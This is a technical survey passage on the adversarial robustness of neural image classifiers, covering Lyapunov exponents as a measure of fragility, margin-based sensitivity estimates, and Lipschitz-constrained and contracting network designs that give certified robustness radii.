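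Several papers turned this reasoning into theorems. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) showed that, for random ReLU networks whose layers narrow with depth, gradient flow or small gradient steps find a perturbation of relative size $1/\sqrt d$ for most inputs. Bubeck and co-authors (2021) proved that a single step is enough for two-layer networks with more hidden units than input dimensions. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, again because such networks are nearly linear at this scale. Montanari and Wu (2022) removed the limits on width and allowed more general activations. Their proof works out the joint distribution of the outputs before and after the step and does not rely on near-linearity.

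Training can remove the property that makes one step sufficient. Twenty steps of PGD lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by about ten percentage points more than the single step of FGSM did.

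## Fragility as the growth of small differences from layer to layer

A network can assign different labels to an image and an almost identical perturbed copy. One explanation is that the layers enlarge the difference between them. On this view, a fragile classifier resembles a chaotic system, in which states that start close together separate exponentially. Edward Lorenz found such behaviour in 1963 in a three-variable model of atmospheric convection. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that this behaviour limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, even with excellent initial measurements.

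Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, illustrates chaos with a simple system that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. On a circle where 0 and 1 are the same point, the starting values 0.37 and 0.38 are 0.01 apart, and the gap doubles at each step, reaching 0.32 after five steps. It cannot keep doubling, because no two points on the circle are more than 0.5 apart. Exponential growth therefore describes only small differences, and in a network it also lasts only as many steps as there are layers.

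### The finite-time Lyapunov exponent

Write the network as a chain of layers, $h_{j+1} = F_j(h_j)$ with $h_0 = x$, and let a second input start at $x + \delta$. If $\delta$ is small, each layer multiplies the difference by its matrix of derivatives $DF_j$. After $k$ layers,

$$h_k(x+\delta) - h_k(x) \approx J_k(x)\,\delta, \qquad J_k(x) = DF_{k-1}(h_{k-1}) \cdots DF_1(h_1)\, DF_0(h_0).$$

The matrix $J_k(x)$ is the Jacobian from the input to layer $k$. It stretches some directions more than others. All differences of length $\varepsilon$ together form a sphere, which $J_k$ turns into an ellipsoid. The longest half-axis of the ellipsoid has length $\varepsilon\sigma_1$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $J_k$. If the difference along this axis had grown by the same factor $e^\lambda$ in every layer, then $e^{\lambda k} = \sigma_1$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the finite-time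 Lyapunov exponent,

$$\lambda_k(x) = \frac1k \log \sigma_1\big(J_k(x)\big).$$

A positive exponent means that at least one direction expands, and a negative one means that every small difference shrinks. For a small Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$ the exponent predicts the largest change that an attacker can cause at layer $k$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \|h_k(x+\delta) - h_k(x)\|_2 \;\approx\; \varepsilon\, e^{k\lambda_k(x)}.$$

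A difference of size $\varepsilon$ that grows exponentially at a constant rate $\lambda > 0$ per layer reaches size 1 after about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\lambda$ layers. In the expanding network of Haber and Ruthotto, differences near the origin grow by a factor of 1.2 per layer, so $\lambda \approx 0.18$ and a difference of 0.01 would take about 25 layers to reach size 1.

The exponent must be computed from the product of all the layers' matrices. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch a difference tenfold, but the two together leave every difference unchanged, so the exponent is 0. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants would give a growth factor of 100 instead of 1.

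The exponent $\lambda_k$ is an average per layer, so two networks with the same exponent but different depths can differ greatly in total growth, $e^{k\lambda_k}$, which is what matters to an attacker. Conversely, the same sixfold growth gives an exponent of 0.18 over ten layers and 0.018 over a hundred.

The formula also assumes a Euclidean budget. If the budget limits each pixel value separately, the largest possible change can be up to $\sqrt{d}$ times as large, or about 55 times on CIFAR-10. It reaches the full factor of $\sqrt{d}$ only if the most stretched direction has entries of equal magnitude.

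One can estimate the exponent of a deep network without forming $J_k$ by following a reference input and a slightly displaced copy through the layers. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) records the logarithm of the stretch at each layer, then shrinks the difference back to its original size to keep the linear approximation valid. The average of the logarithms estimates the exponent. This estimate can be too low in a network with few layers, because a randomly chosen difference turns only gradually towards the direction that grows fastest.

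### Random networks, and what training does to them

Whether a network with random weights expands differences depends mainly on the size of the weights. Take wide ReLU layers with $N$ units each and independent weights with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$. The weights multiply the squared length of a difference by about $N\sigma_w^2$. ReLU then removes about half of it, because about half of the units are inactive. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared length by

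$$\chi = \tfrac12 N \sigma_w^2, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \lambda = \tfrac12 \log \chi .$$

Physicists call the network ordered if $\chi < 1$ and chaotic if $\chi > 1$. With 100 units per layer, the transition occurs at a variance of 0.02. A variance of 0.03 gives $\chi = 1.5$, and a small difference grows about 58-fold over 20 layers. Other activation functions change the constant from one half but produce the same kind of transition.

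Engineers already had a reason to start training near the transition. The gradients that update the early weights pass backwards through the same matrices, so they vanish in a strongly ordered network and explode in a strongly chaotic one.

In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) trained networks with eight hidden layers of 50 units from ordered, critical and chaotic initialisations. In all three cases, the exponents of the different inputs ended up centred around zero. A trained network of this kind therefore expands differences at some inputs and shrinks them at others, and is not chaotic on average.

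To see where the exponents are large, Storm and colleagues used 40,000 points in the plane, with a circle separating the two classes. They trained tanh networks of various widths and depths with squared loss on the targets $+1$ and $-1$, and every network classified at least 98% of the points correctly. In narrow, deep networks, the large exponents formed a ridge along the circle, and the direction of greatest stretch was perpendicular to it. In effect, the network had created two basins, one for each class, with the ridge as the border between them.

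On this ridge, the total growth $e^{k\lambda_k}$ stopped increasing once the network was deep enough. Storm and colleagues attribute this to the task, which requires the output to change by an amount of order 1 over the distance between neighbouring training points of opposite classes. If that distance is 0.02, an expansion of roughly 50 to 100 is sufficient, and training does not favour further expansion, whether the network has ten layers or fifty. The ridge faded as the networks got wider, although they still classified well. Very wide networks can separate the classes by mapping the points into a space with many dimensions, where even random hidden weights achieve much of the separation.

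A similar pattern appeared on MNIST, in a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units that reached 98.88% accuracy. Typical images of a digit had small or negative exponents, and the network misclassified images with large exponents more often. Ten networks trained from different initial weights also disagreed more about those images. As an attack gradually turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent rose from a small value to a large one, then fell again.

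This path is a single example, but it shows two limits of the exponent as a warning sign. The exponent was low at the original image, yet the attack still reached a region of high expansion. The exponent had then fallen by the time the attack finished, so checking for high values would have missed the adversarial image. Some researchers have tried to detect adversarial images by their exponents. Kent objects, for a related reason, that an adversarial image is not necessarily a better starting point for further attacks than the original.

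### Kent's susceptibility ratio

Kent measured the growth of differences on photographs and with actual attacks. For a network $h$, an image $x$ and an adversarial perturbation $\delta$, the susceptibility ratio is

$$\psi = \frac{|h(x) - h(x+\delta)|}{|\delta|}, \qquad |v| = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\dim v}\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

The ratio for the whole network, $\hat\Psi$, is the geometric mean of $\psi$ over many images and several perturbation sizes. It corresponds to the total growth $e^{k\lambda_k}$, but for a finite perturbation found by an attack. The attack took five gradient steps to increase the change in the output, projecting onto a sphere of fixed radius after each one.

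The norm $|v|$ divides by the number of entries, which makes $\hat\Psi$ larger than the ratio of Euclidean lengths when the input has many more entries than the output. Kent used Food-101, a set of food photographs in 101 classes. If the photographs have 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a common size for such networks, dividing $\hat\Psi$ by about 39 gives the Euclidean ratio.

In one experiment with an 18-layer residual network, perturbations of size 0.0001 grew by a factor of about 747 between the input and the output, which is an average exponent of 0.37 per layer. The growth factor stayed roughly constant when Kent varied the perturbation size by three orders of magnitude, so the linear approximation held over that range.

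Depth had a large effect in untrained networks. Kent built plain convolutional networks with 2 to 64 layers and measured them twice, first with random weights on random noise and then after training on Food-101. These are the values of $\hat\Psi$ for the networks with 32 channels per layer:

| Layers | Random weights, noise as input | Trained, photographs as input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.75 | 579 |
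| 4 | 1.02 | 1,470 |
| 8 | 2.79 | 2,144 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 2,361 |
| 32 | 109 | 3,163 |
| 64 | 96 | 2,046 |

From 2 to 32 layers, the ratio rises 146-fold with random weights but only about fivefold after training. At 64 layers it falls in both columns, and Kent does not explain why. The number of channels made little difference. Among trained residual networks, $\hat\Psi$ was 781 with 18 layers and 847 with 152, so the exponent per layer fell from 0.37 to 0.04. Kent concludes that depth makes networks more susceptible, but the results for trained networks support this mainly up to about eight layers. The levelling off resembles the saturation that Storm and colleagues found on their ridges. Kent also acknowledges that other researchers found deeper networks more robust than wider ones.

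Kent's best evidence that the ratio is related to robustness is its correlation of $-0.911$ with accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.01. However, the networks had all trained on the same photographs with the same loss for the same number of epochs, and Kent selected test images that they all classified correctly. Under these conditions, the networks may also have had similar margins between their highest scores, in which case the ratio would rank them well by robustness.

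$\hat\Psi$ could not do so in general, because it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the scores of a network by 10 multiplies $\hat\Psi$ by 10 without changing any prediction on clean or attacked images. Training with cross-entropy tends to increase the scores, since larger scores lower the loss on images the network already classifies correctly. Differences in scale may therefore explain part of the difference between the two columns of the table.

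### Training against large exponents

If large exponents cause fragility, penalizing them during training should reduce it. Researchers tried this with neural ODEs on 4,000 points that form two interlocking half-moons in the plane. They ran the differential equation from time 0 to time 10. The penalty was the average of the largest exponent at each training point, with values below 0.05 counted as 0.05.

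When the penalty covered the whole interval, it lowered the exponents almost everywhere but left the predictions nearly unchanged, because the linear layer that follows the differential equation can compensate for the contraction. If the flow halves the distances between all its end points and the linear layer doubles its weights, the classifier stays exactly the same, although every exponent falls by $(\log 2)/10 \approx 0.07$.

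A penalty on the exponents between time 0 and time 2 had a clearer effect. In this network, the curved boundary between the half-moons straightened mostly during the early part of the flow. Training with the penalty removed part of the ridge and widened the strip where the predicted probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. The classifier still separated the training points. A second neural ODE, whose vector field changed at fixed times, gave a similar result with a penalty up to time 6. Penalising only the early part also saves computation, because the work needed to compute the penalty's gradient grows with the square of the interval's length.

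The researchers inferred greater robustness from the wider strip but did not report robust accuracy under an attack. A wider strip means fewer confident mistakes near the boundary, which helps if the defender can reject uncertain inputs. But if the boundary stays in the same place, every point is as far from it as before, so an attacker who only needs a wrong label does not need a larger perturbation.

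### Expansion without a boundary, and a boundary without expansion

Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, worked out mathematically when a ridge of large exponents coincides with the decision boundary. They start with two equally common classes whose inputs form Gaussian clouds with centres $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The best boundary is the plane halfway between the centres. Let $r$ be the distance of an input from this plane, with a negative sign on the side of class 0. The logarithm of the odds in favour of class 1 is then

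$$\frac{\|x-\mu_0\|^2 - \|x-\mu_1\|^2}{2\sigma^2} = \alpha r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|}{\sigma^2}.$$

A network that has learned the correct probabilities outputs $p = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha r})$ for class 1. Only movement along $r$ changes this output, so the largest singular value is the slope of $p$:

$$\frac{dp}{dr} = \alpha\, p\,(1-p) = \frac{\alpha}{4}\,\mathrm{sech}^2\!\Big(\frac{\alpha r}{2}\Big).$$

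If the centres are 2 apart and the variance is 0.5, then $\alpha = 4$. The expansion peaks exactly on the boundary, as the chaos analogy would suggest. It is 1.0 there and about 0.07 at $r = 1$, the centre of class 1. Panahi and colleagues trained a small tanh network on 20,000 samples with $\alpha = 2$. It followed the formula closely, with an average expansion on the boundary of 0.507, against a theoretical 0.5.

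The same example shows that a classifier can be fragile without a positive exponent. The logarithm of 1.0 is 0, so with $\alpha = 4$ the exponent is zero on the boundary and negative everywhere else. Yet an input at $r = 0.05$ changes class if an attacker moves it by slightly more than 0.05. The layers don't have to enlarge the perturbation, because the input starts close to the boundary.

The peak also depends on where in the network one measures. Most networks compute the probability from a raw score, the logit, in a last step that has no weights. With cross-entropy the best logit for this problem is the log-odds $\alpha r$ itself, a straight line. With squared loss on the targets $-1$ and $+1$, it is $\tanh(\alpha r/2)$, which flattens out on both sides. For $\alpha = 4$, the expansion is as follows:

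| Output | Expansion at $r = 0$ | Expansion at $r = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability, cross-entropy | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Logit, squared loss | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Logit, cross-entropy | 4.0 | 4.0 |

All three outputs agree on the label of every input, but a map of the exponents would show a ridge for two of them and a uniform plane for the third. Storm and colleagues used squared loss in their circle experiment, which may have favoured the ridges they found. However, they measured the exponent in the last hidden layer, and the theorem is about the logit.

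With three or more classes, the boundary can even be a local minimum of the expansion. Panahi and colleagues place the centres of three classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle. On the boundary between two of the classes, the probabilities are $(a, a, 1-2a)$ with $a$ between 1/3 and 1/2. The expansion is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which equals $a$ on the boundary. For $a = 0.35$, a short move towards the first class changes the probabilities from $(0.35, 0.35, 0.30)$ to about $(0.46, 0.25, 0.29)$ and raises the eigenvalue from 0.35 to 0.375, so the expansion increases as the input leaves the boundary.

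This happens only where all three classes are nearly tied, for $a$ below about 0.379. Further out, the boundary is a maximum again. In both cases the direction of greatest stretch is perpendicular to the boundary. An attacker who follows it initially moves towards the other class, but cannot tell from the amount of stretch how far away that class is.

The last layer may also ignore part of what the hidden layers compute, so the boundary need not be where the hidden exponent is highest. Panahi and colleagues construct a network with two hidden values, $\tanh(x_1)$ and $\tanh(2(x_1 - 1))$, and a logit that uses only the first. The expansion in the hidden layer is 1.01 at the boundary, $x_1 = 0$, and 2.04 at $x_1 = 1$, where almost all of it is in the value that the logit ignores. Between the same two points, the expansion in the direction that the logit uses falls from 1 to 0.42.

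### Dividing the margin by the sensitivity

The exponent does not account for the margin, as an example from Kent shows. Two classifiers receive perturbations of equal size. The first classifier's probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, and the second's change from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55. The first output moved three times as far, but only the second changed its label. Kent uses the example to argue that distance to the boundary is a questionable measure of robustness, since the first classifier scores better on it for being confident, perhaps without good reason. That is a fair point about which classifier to trust, but robust accuracy counts labels, and whether a label changes depends on how the change in the scores compares with the margin.

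The simplest such comparison divides the margin by its own sensitivity. Let $m(x)$ now be the margin over one particular competitor. To first order, the nearest input at which the two scores are equal lies at a distance of

$$\rho(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_2}.$$

With several classes, one takes the smallest value of $\rho$ over all competing classes. For a budget that limits each pixel separately, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Multiplying all scores by 10 leaves $\rho$ unchanged, which removes the problem of scale. The gradient of the margin also excludes any expansion that does not affect the difference between the two scores.

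Kent proposes a cruder version that divides the distance from the output to the nearest tie by $\hat\Psi$, so it requires no gradient for the individual image. Suppose a network gives five classes the scores 2.1, 0.6, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.1. At the nearest tie, the first two scores are both 1.35, which is a distance of 0.474 in Kent's norm. With $\hat\Psi = 25$, the estimated radius is 0.019. Kent presents this as a fast approximation to a certified radius but warns that it will be much too large, because $\hat\Psi$ is an average and a certificate requires the maximum. For a single image the estimate can also be too small, because the attack used to compute $\hat\Psi$ looks for any large change in the output, including one that raises all the scores together and brings no tie closer.

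First-order sensitivity therefore remains useful when combined with the margin, even given everything Panahi and colleagues proved. In their Gaussian example with $\alpha = 4$ and $r = 1$, the cross-entropy logit and its slope are both 4, so their ratio gives an estimated distance of 1, which is the true distance. The estimate is exact because the expansion is uniform, which is also why the boundary was not visible on the map of exponents.

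The other two outputs give much worse estimates at the same point. The probability is 0.482 above one half and its slope is 0.0707, which gives an estimate of 6.8. The squared-loss logit also gives 6.8. Both estimates equal $\sinh(\alpha r)/\alpha$, which is accurate near the boundary but grows exponentially away from it because the output curve flattens. At a true distance of 0.1 the estimate is 0.103, and at 0.5 it is already 0.91.

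Panahi and colleagues seem to have run into this problem in an experiment. They trained a small network on two interlocking half-moons with cross-entropy, then continued training one copy as before and another with added penalties on expansion away from the boundary, hidden expansion that does not affect the logit, and changes to the logits. The penalties concentrated the hidden expansion near the boundary. Of 4,813 test points, the number with more expansion than the nearest point on the boundary fell from 924 to 6. Accuracy was about 97% for both copies. The median of $\rho$ rose from 0.95 to 2.18, which Panahi and colleagues count as an improvement in robustness.

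The true distances probably changed far less, because the penalty on changes to the logits was meant to keep the boundary in place. The new median of 2.18 is also implausibly large. In the usual form of this data set, the half-moons have radius 1, and without noise every point lies within about 1.12 of a point of the other class. A classifier that labels both points correctly must have its boundary between them, so at that scale neither point can be 2.18 from the boundary. A more likely explanation for the large median is that the logit now flattens out away from the boundary, as the squared-loss logit does. Attacking both copies would have settled the question.

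The estimate can also be too small. If the margin at distance $r$ from the boundary is $r^3$, then at $r = 1$ the margin is 1 and its slope is 3, so the estimate is one third of the true distance. The accuracy of $\rho$ therefore depends on how much the gradient changes between the image and the boundary.

With gradient masking, the error in the estimated distance to the boundary has no upper limit. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the image enters the network. The exponent is then minus infinity almost everywhere and the estimated distance is infinite, although moving a pixel to the next level may flip the label. No measurement at the image alone can rule this out. A guarantee requires an upper bound on the sensitivity at every point within the perturbation budget, and some networks are designed to provide one.

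## Networks built so that nearby inputs never move apart

A known Lipschitz constant $L$ limits a network's sensitivity at every input, but for an ordinary trained network, the product of the layers' constants is usually too large to be useful. For example, fifty layers that can each double a distance give $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Exact verification of individual images does not scale, because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

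The alternative is to use only layers that cannot increase the distance between any two inputs. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is then at most 1 at any depth, and the network is trained for accuracy within that bound. Brau and colleagues point out that estimating $L$ more accurately after training would not be enough, because the decision boundary would stay as close to the images as before.

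### The margin certificate

Let $F(x)$ be the vector of class scores, $L$ its Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm, and $m(x)$ the margin between the highest score and the runner-up. If

$$m(x) > \sqrt2\, L\, \varepsilon,$$

no perturbation of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ or less changes the label. To see why, write the gap between the predicted class $y$ and a competitor $j$ as $F_y - F_j = (e_y - e_j)^\top F$, where $e_y$ and $e_j$ are unit vectors along the two score axes. The vector $e_y - e_j$ has length $\sqrt2$. The perturbation moves $F$ by at most $L\varepsilon$, so it changes the gap by at most $\sqrt2 L\varepsilon$, and a larger gap stays positive.

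The simpler proof given earlier requires a margin of $2L\varepsilon$ because it allows for both scores changing by the full $L\varepsilon$. This margin is larger than necessary in the Euclidean norm, where the score vector cannot move that far along two axes at once. If the budget limits each pixel separately and $L$ is measured in the matching norm, both scores can change by $L\varepsilon$ and the factor of 2 is correct.

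Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has $L = 1$ and gives an image the top scores 1.0 and 0.5. The margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is $0.5/\sqrt2 \approx 0.354$. Papers on these networks usually report results at Euclidean budgets of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which require margins of about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. The image is therefore certified at the first two budgets but not at the third. The looser formula gives a radius of 0.25, which is enough only for the first budget.

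Even the largest of these budgets is less than a quarter of the Euclidean change that the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value permits.

### The logarithmic norm

For a network that works as a flow, $\dot z = f(z)$, the bound comes from the rate at which two trajectories separate. Let $d = z' - z$ be their difference. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|d\|_2^2 = 2\, d^\top\big(f(z') - f(z)\big).$$

Only the part of the relative motion that points along $d$ changes the distance. For a linear field $f(z) = Az$ the right side is $2d^\top A d$, and its largest possible value for a given length of $d$ depends on the symmetric part of $A$:

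$$d^\top A d \le \mu_2(A)\,\|d\|_2^2, \qquad \mu_2(A) = \lambda_{\max}\!\Big(\frac{A + A^\top}{2}\Big).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, and $\mu_2$ is the logarithmic norm of $A$. For a nonlinear field one applies it to the Jacobian $J(z)$ of $f$. If $\mu_2(J(z)) \le -c$ for every $z$, then

$$\|z'(t) - z(t)\|_2 \le e^{-ct}\,\|z'(0) - z(0)\|_2 .$$

Ehrhardt and colleagues derive this inequality step by step. The flow is contracting if $c > 0$ and non-expansive if $c = 0$, which means that distances never grow. If $c < 0$, distances can grow by at most a factor of $e^{|c|T}$ over a time $T$.

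Other norms have their own version,

$$\mu(A) = \lim_{h \to 0^+} \frac{\|I + hA\| - 1}{h},$$

which is the growth rate over a very short Euler step. Unlike an ordinary norm, it can be negative. For the norm that measures the largest entry, *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (2021) gives the formula $\mu_\infty(A) = \max_i \big(A_{ii} + \sum_{j\ne i}|A_{ij}|\big)$, up to optional weights on the entries.

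Haber and Ruthotto judged stability by the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which is a weaker test. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are $-1$, so every difference eventually vanishes. But $\mu_2(A) = 4$, and a difference that starts as $(0,1)$ becomes about $(3.68, 0.37)$ at time 1, which is 3.7 times as long. A neural ODE that stops at time 1 therefore enlarges this perturbation. *Contractivity of neural ODEs* (2024) requires a bound on the logarithmic norm because asymptotic stability alone does not guarantee that errors shrink steadily.

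The same system is contracting in a different norm. If the second coordinate is weighted 20 times as heavily as the first, the weighted $\mu_\infty$ is $-0.5$. But converting back to the unweighted norm can loosen the bound by a factor of 20, so a claim that a network is contracting is of little use for judging robustness unless the norm is known.

### Layers from a convex potential

Two points that follow the gradient flow $\dot x = -\nabla V(x)$ of a convex function $V$ never get further apart. The Hessian of $V$ has no negative eigenvalues, so the flow's Jacobian, $-\nabla^2 V(x)$, has a logarithmic norm of at most zero.

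Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, turned this into a layer. Their potential is

$$V(x) = \sum_i \gamma(w_i^\top x + b_i),$$

where $\gamma$ is a convex function whose slope is the activation $\sigma$. For ReLU, $\gamma(s)$ is $s^2/2$ for positive $s$ and zero otherwise. If the vectors $w_i$ form the rows of a matrix $W$, the gradient of $V$ is $W^\top\sigma(Wx+b)$, and one Euler step gives

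$$x \mapsto x - h\,W^\top \sigma(Wx + b).$$

This is a residual layer with two weight matrices, except that the second is minus the transpose of the first. The flow's Jacobian is $-W^\top D W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes between 0 and 1. For any difference $v$,

$$-v^\top W^\top D W v = -\sum_i D_{ii}\,(Wv)_i^2 \le 0,$$

so training can choose any $W$ without making the flow expansive.

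The Euler step needs a condition on $h$. Its Jacobian $I - hW^\top D W$ is symmetric, with eigenvalues between $1 - h\|W\|_2^2$ and 1, where $\|W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of $W$. None of them exceeds 1 in magnitude as long as

$$0 \le h \le \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}.$$

For a scalar input with $W = 2$, $b = 0$ and ReLU, the limit on $h$ is 0.5. The layer leaves negative inputs unchanged and multiplies positive inputs by $1 - 4h$. At $h = 0.25$ it sends every positive input to 0. At $h = 0.5$ it flips the sign of positive inputs, which preserves the distances between them. At $h = 1$ it multiplies them by $-3$, which triples those distances.

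Meunier and colleagues always use the largest permitted step, $h = 2/\|W\|_2^2$, and call the result a convex potential layer (CPL). Their classifier stacks up to 120 convolutional and 15 fully connected CPLs. Between layers, zero-padding adds channels and truncation removes entries. Neither operation increases a distance, so the whole network has $L \le 1$, and the certified radius of an image is its margin divided by $\sqrt2$.

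The certificate depends on an accurate value of $\|W\|_2$. Power iteration estimates this norm by repeatedly applying $W$ and $W^\top$ to a vector until the vector lines up with the direction that $W$ stretches most. One iteration per training step is enough because the weights change slowly, but Meunier and colleagues run 100 before certifying. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early would make $h$ slightly too large and invalidate the certificate.

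Ehrhardt and colleagues instead fix the total time $T$ of a block and divide it into as many steps as the limit on $h$ requires. Larger weights then increase the computation rather than shorten the total time.

A single step size for the whole layer can waste much of its capacity. Suppose $W$ has two perpendicular rows of lengths 1 and 10. The largest allowed step is $h = 2/100$, so the second unit fully reflects the input's component along its row, while the first only scales the component along its row by 0.98. The SLL layer, introduced by Araujo and co-authors in 2023, gives each unit its own step, $2/\sum_j |w_i^\top w_j|$. In this example, both units produce full reflections and the layer is still non-expansive.

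### Euler steps that lose the property

The step-size limit for convex potentials depends on the symmetry of the Jacobian. A rotation has none. If $A^\top = -A$, the flow $\dot x = Ax$ preserves all distances exactly, but an Euler step gives

$$\|(I + hA)v\|_2^2 = \|v\|_2^2 + h^2\|Av\|_2^2 ,$$

which is larger than $\|v\|_2^2$ for every $h > 0$ unless $Av = 0$. Haber and Ruthotto's rotating network, with eigenvalues $\pm i$ and $h = 0.1$, enlarges small differences near the origin by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$ per layer. That is only 5% over ten layers. Over a thousand layers it would be a factor of about 145.

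If a strictly contracting flow also rotates, Euler steps may have to be small to keep nearby inputs from moving apart. For a field that contracts at rate $c$ and has Lipschitz constant $K$, an Euler step of size $h$ multiplies squared distances by at most $1 - 2hc + h^2K^2$. This bound guarantees no expansion only when $h \le 2c/K^2$, which goes to zero with $c$. For the negative gradient of a convex potential, the limit is $2/K$, even where the potential is flat.

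There are several ways to discretise a rotation safely. The midpoint method evaluates the field halfway between the old and new states, which with $h = 1$ gives

$$x \mapsto \Big(I - \frac{A}{2}\Big)^{-1}\Big(I + \frac{A}{2}\Big)x .$$

This matrix, the Cayley transform of $A/2$, is orthogonal, so it preserves every distance. The exact solution, a matrix exponential, does too. Meunier and colleagues show that two existing designs correspond to these matrices, Cayley layers to the first and skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) to the second.

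They reject the implicit Euler method, which evaluates the field at the new state, because they say it increases the norm in this case. It actually decreases the norm. Its step satisfies $\|x_{\text{old}}\|_2^2 = \|x_{\text{new}}\|_2^2 + h^2\|Ax_{\text{new}}\|_2^2$, so distances shrink. A certificate would remain valid, although a deep network would gradually lose information. For convex potentials, the implicit method is non-expansive with any step size, but Meunier and colleagues found it far too slow to train.

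### Limiting or penalising expansion in neural ODEs

Most neural ODEs do not follow a convex potential. A common form is $\dot x = \sigma(Ax + b)$, with Jacobian $DA$, where $D$ again contains the activation slopes. It is not enough to check $A$ itself. For

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -4 \\ 4 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the logarithmic norm is $-1$. Where the first unit has slope 1 and the second has slope 0.1, the logarithmic norm of $DA$ is about $+1.3$, so nearby states can separate.

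De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, therefore work with the worst case over all permitted slopes,

$$\nu(A) = \max_D\, \mu_2(DA),$$

which limits the growth of any difference to $e^{\nu(A)T}$. They first train the network normally. If $\nu(A)$ is above a chosen target, they look for the smallest change to $A$, measured by the sum of its squared entries, that brings it down to the target. An inner loop finds the best change of a given size by following a gradient flow, and an outer loop adjusts the size with a method like Newton's. They then fix the new matrix and retrain the other parameters, which about doubles the training time.

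Unlike a penalty, this procedure gives a bound for every input, but the bound is reliable only if the search finds the worst $D$. The maximum lies at a corner of the box of permitted slopes, where each slope is at its lower or upper limit, and a network with 64 units has $2^{64}$ corners.

A small $\nu$ does not by itself give a useful certificate, because the other layers also affect the full network's Lipschitz constant. On MNIST this constant is at most $e^{\nu}\|A_1\|_2$, where $A_1$ is the first layer and the integration time is 1. On CIFAR-10 the bound includes the norms of three convolutional layers, which De Marinis and colleagues fix at their values from ordinary training.

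Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, leave the weights free and add a penalty to the training loss. One version penalises expansion in the Jacobian at the states that the training images pass through, so it says nothing definite about states between them. A cheaper version penalises the weights themselves. It comes from a sufficient condition for contraction: for activation slopes between $\kappa$ and $\bar\kappa$, every unit $i$ should satisfy

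$$-2\kappa W_{ii} > \rho + \bar\kappa \sum_{j \ne i}\big(|W_{ij}| + |W_{ji}|\big).$$

If the trained weights pass this test, the continuous flow contracts everywhere. The squared distance between trajectories shrinks at rate $\rho$, so the distance shrinks at rate $\rho/2$, although Zakwan and colleagues state the rate $\rho$ for the distance. The penalty only encourages the weights to pass, and training also has to reduce the classification loss, which can favor other weights.

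The condition is also very strict. In the experiments $\kappa = 0.1$, $\bar\kappa = 1$ and $\rho = 2$, so each unit's weight on itself must be below $-10$ minus five times the sum of its other incoming and outgoing weights. In such a network, each unit mostly decays towards a value of its own and is little affected by the others.

The experiments used an integration time of 0.1, so full contraction at $\rho = 2$ would guarantee only that differences shrink by about 10%. The first convolution and the final classification layer are unconstrained and could easily undo this. Average accuracy on clean, noisy and FGSM-perturbed MNIST images hardly changed when $\rho$ varied from 0.1 to 15, although the guaranteed shrinkage would have varied from 0.5% to 53%. This suggests that the contraction rate was not the main reason the penalised networks withstood noise and PGD better than the unpenalised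 ones. The penalty also makes most weights smaller, which could have helped on its own.

Penalties have the same weakness in networks with ordinary layers. Brau and colleagues describe Parseval networks, an early design from 2017 that penalises the distance between $W^\top W$ and the identity matrix. Training makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. If each of fifty layers has a norm of 1.05, the product is 11.5, and the certified radius for a given margin is less than a tenth of what exact orthogonality would give. The certificate is still valid if one computes it from the measured norms.

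### What the bound costs in accuracy

A classifier can in principle have a Lipschitz constant of 1 without losing accuracy. For any decision boundary between two classes, the signed distance to the boundary (positive on one side, negative on the other) gives the same labels and never changes faster than its input. Brau and colleagues discuss classifiers designed to approximate this function, for which the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

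Such a network is harder to train because its scores cannot change sharply. Suppose two images with different labels are 0.2 apart. If the boundary lies halfway between them, a network with $L = 1$ can give each a margin of at most $0.1\sqrt2 \approx 0.14$. With two classes, softmax turns this margin into a probability of only 0.54 for the correct label. Training would make an ordinary network's scores steeper, but the bound prevents that here. The loss on these images therefore stays high even when both are labeled correctly, and training may leave one of them misclassified in order to fit easier images.

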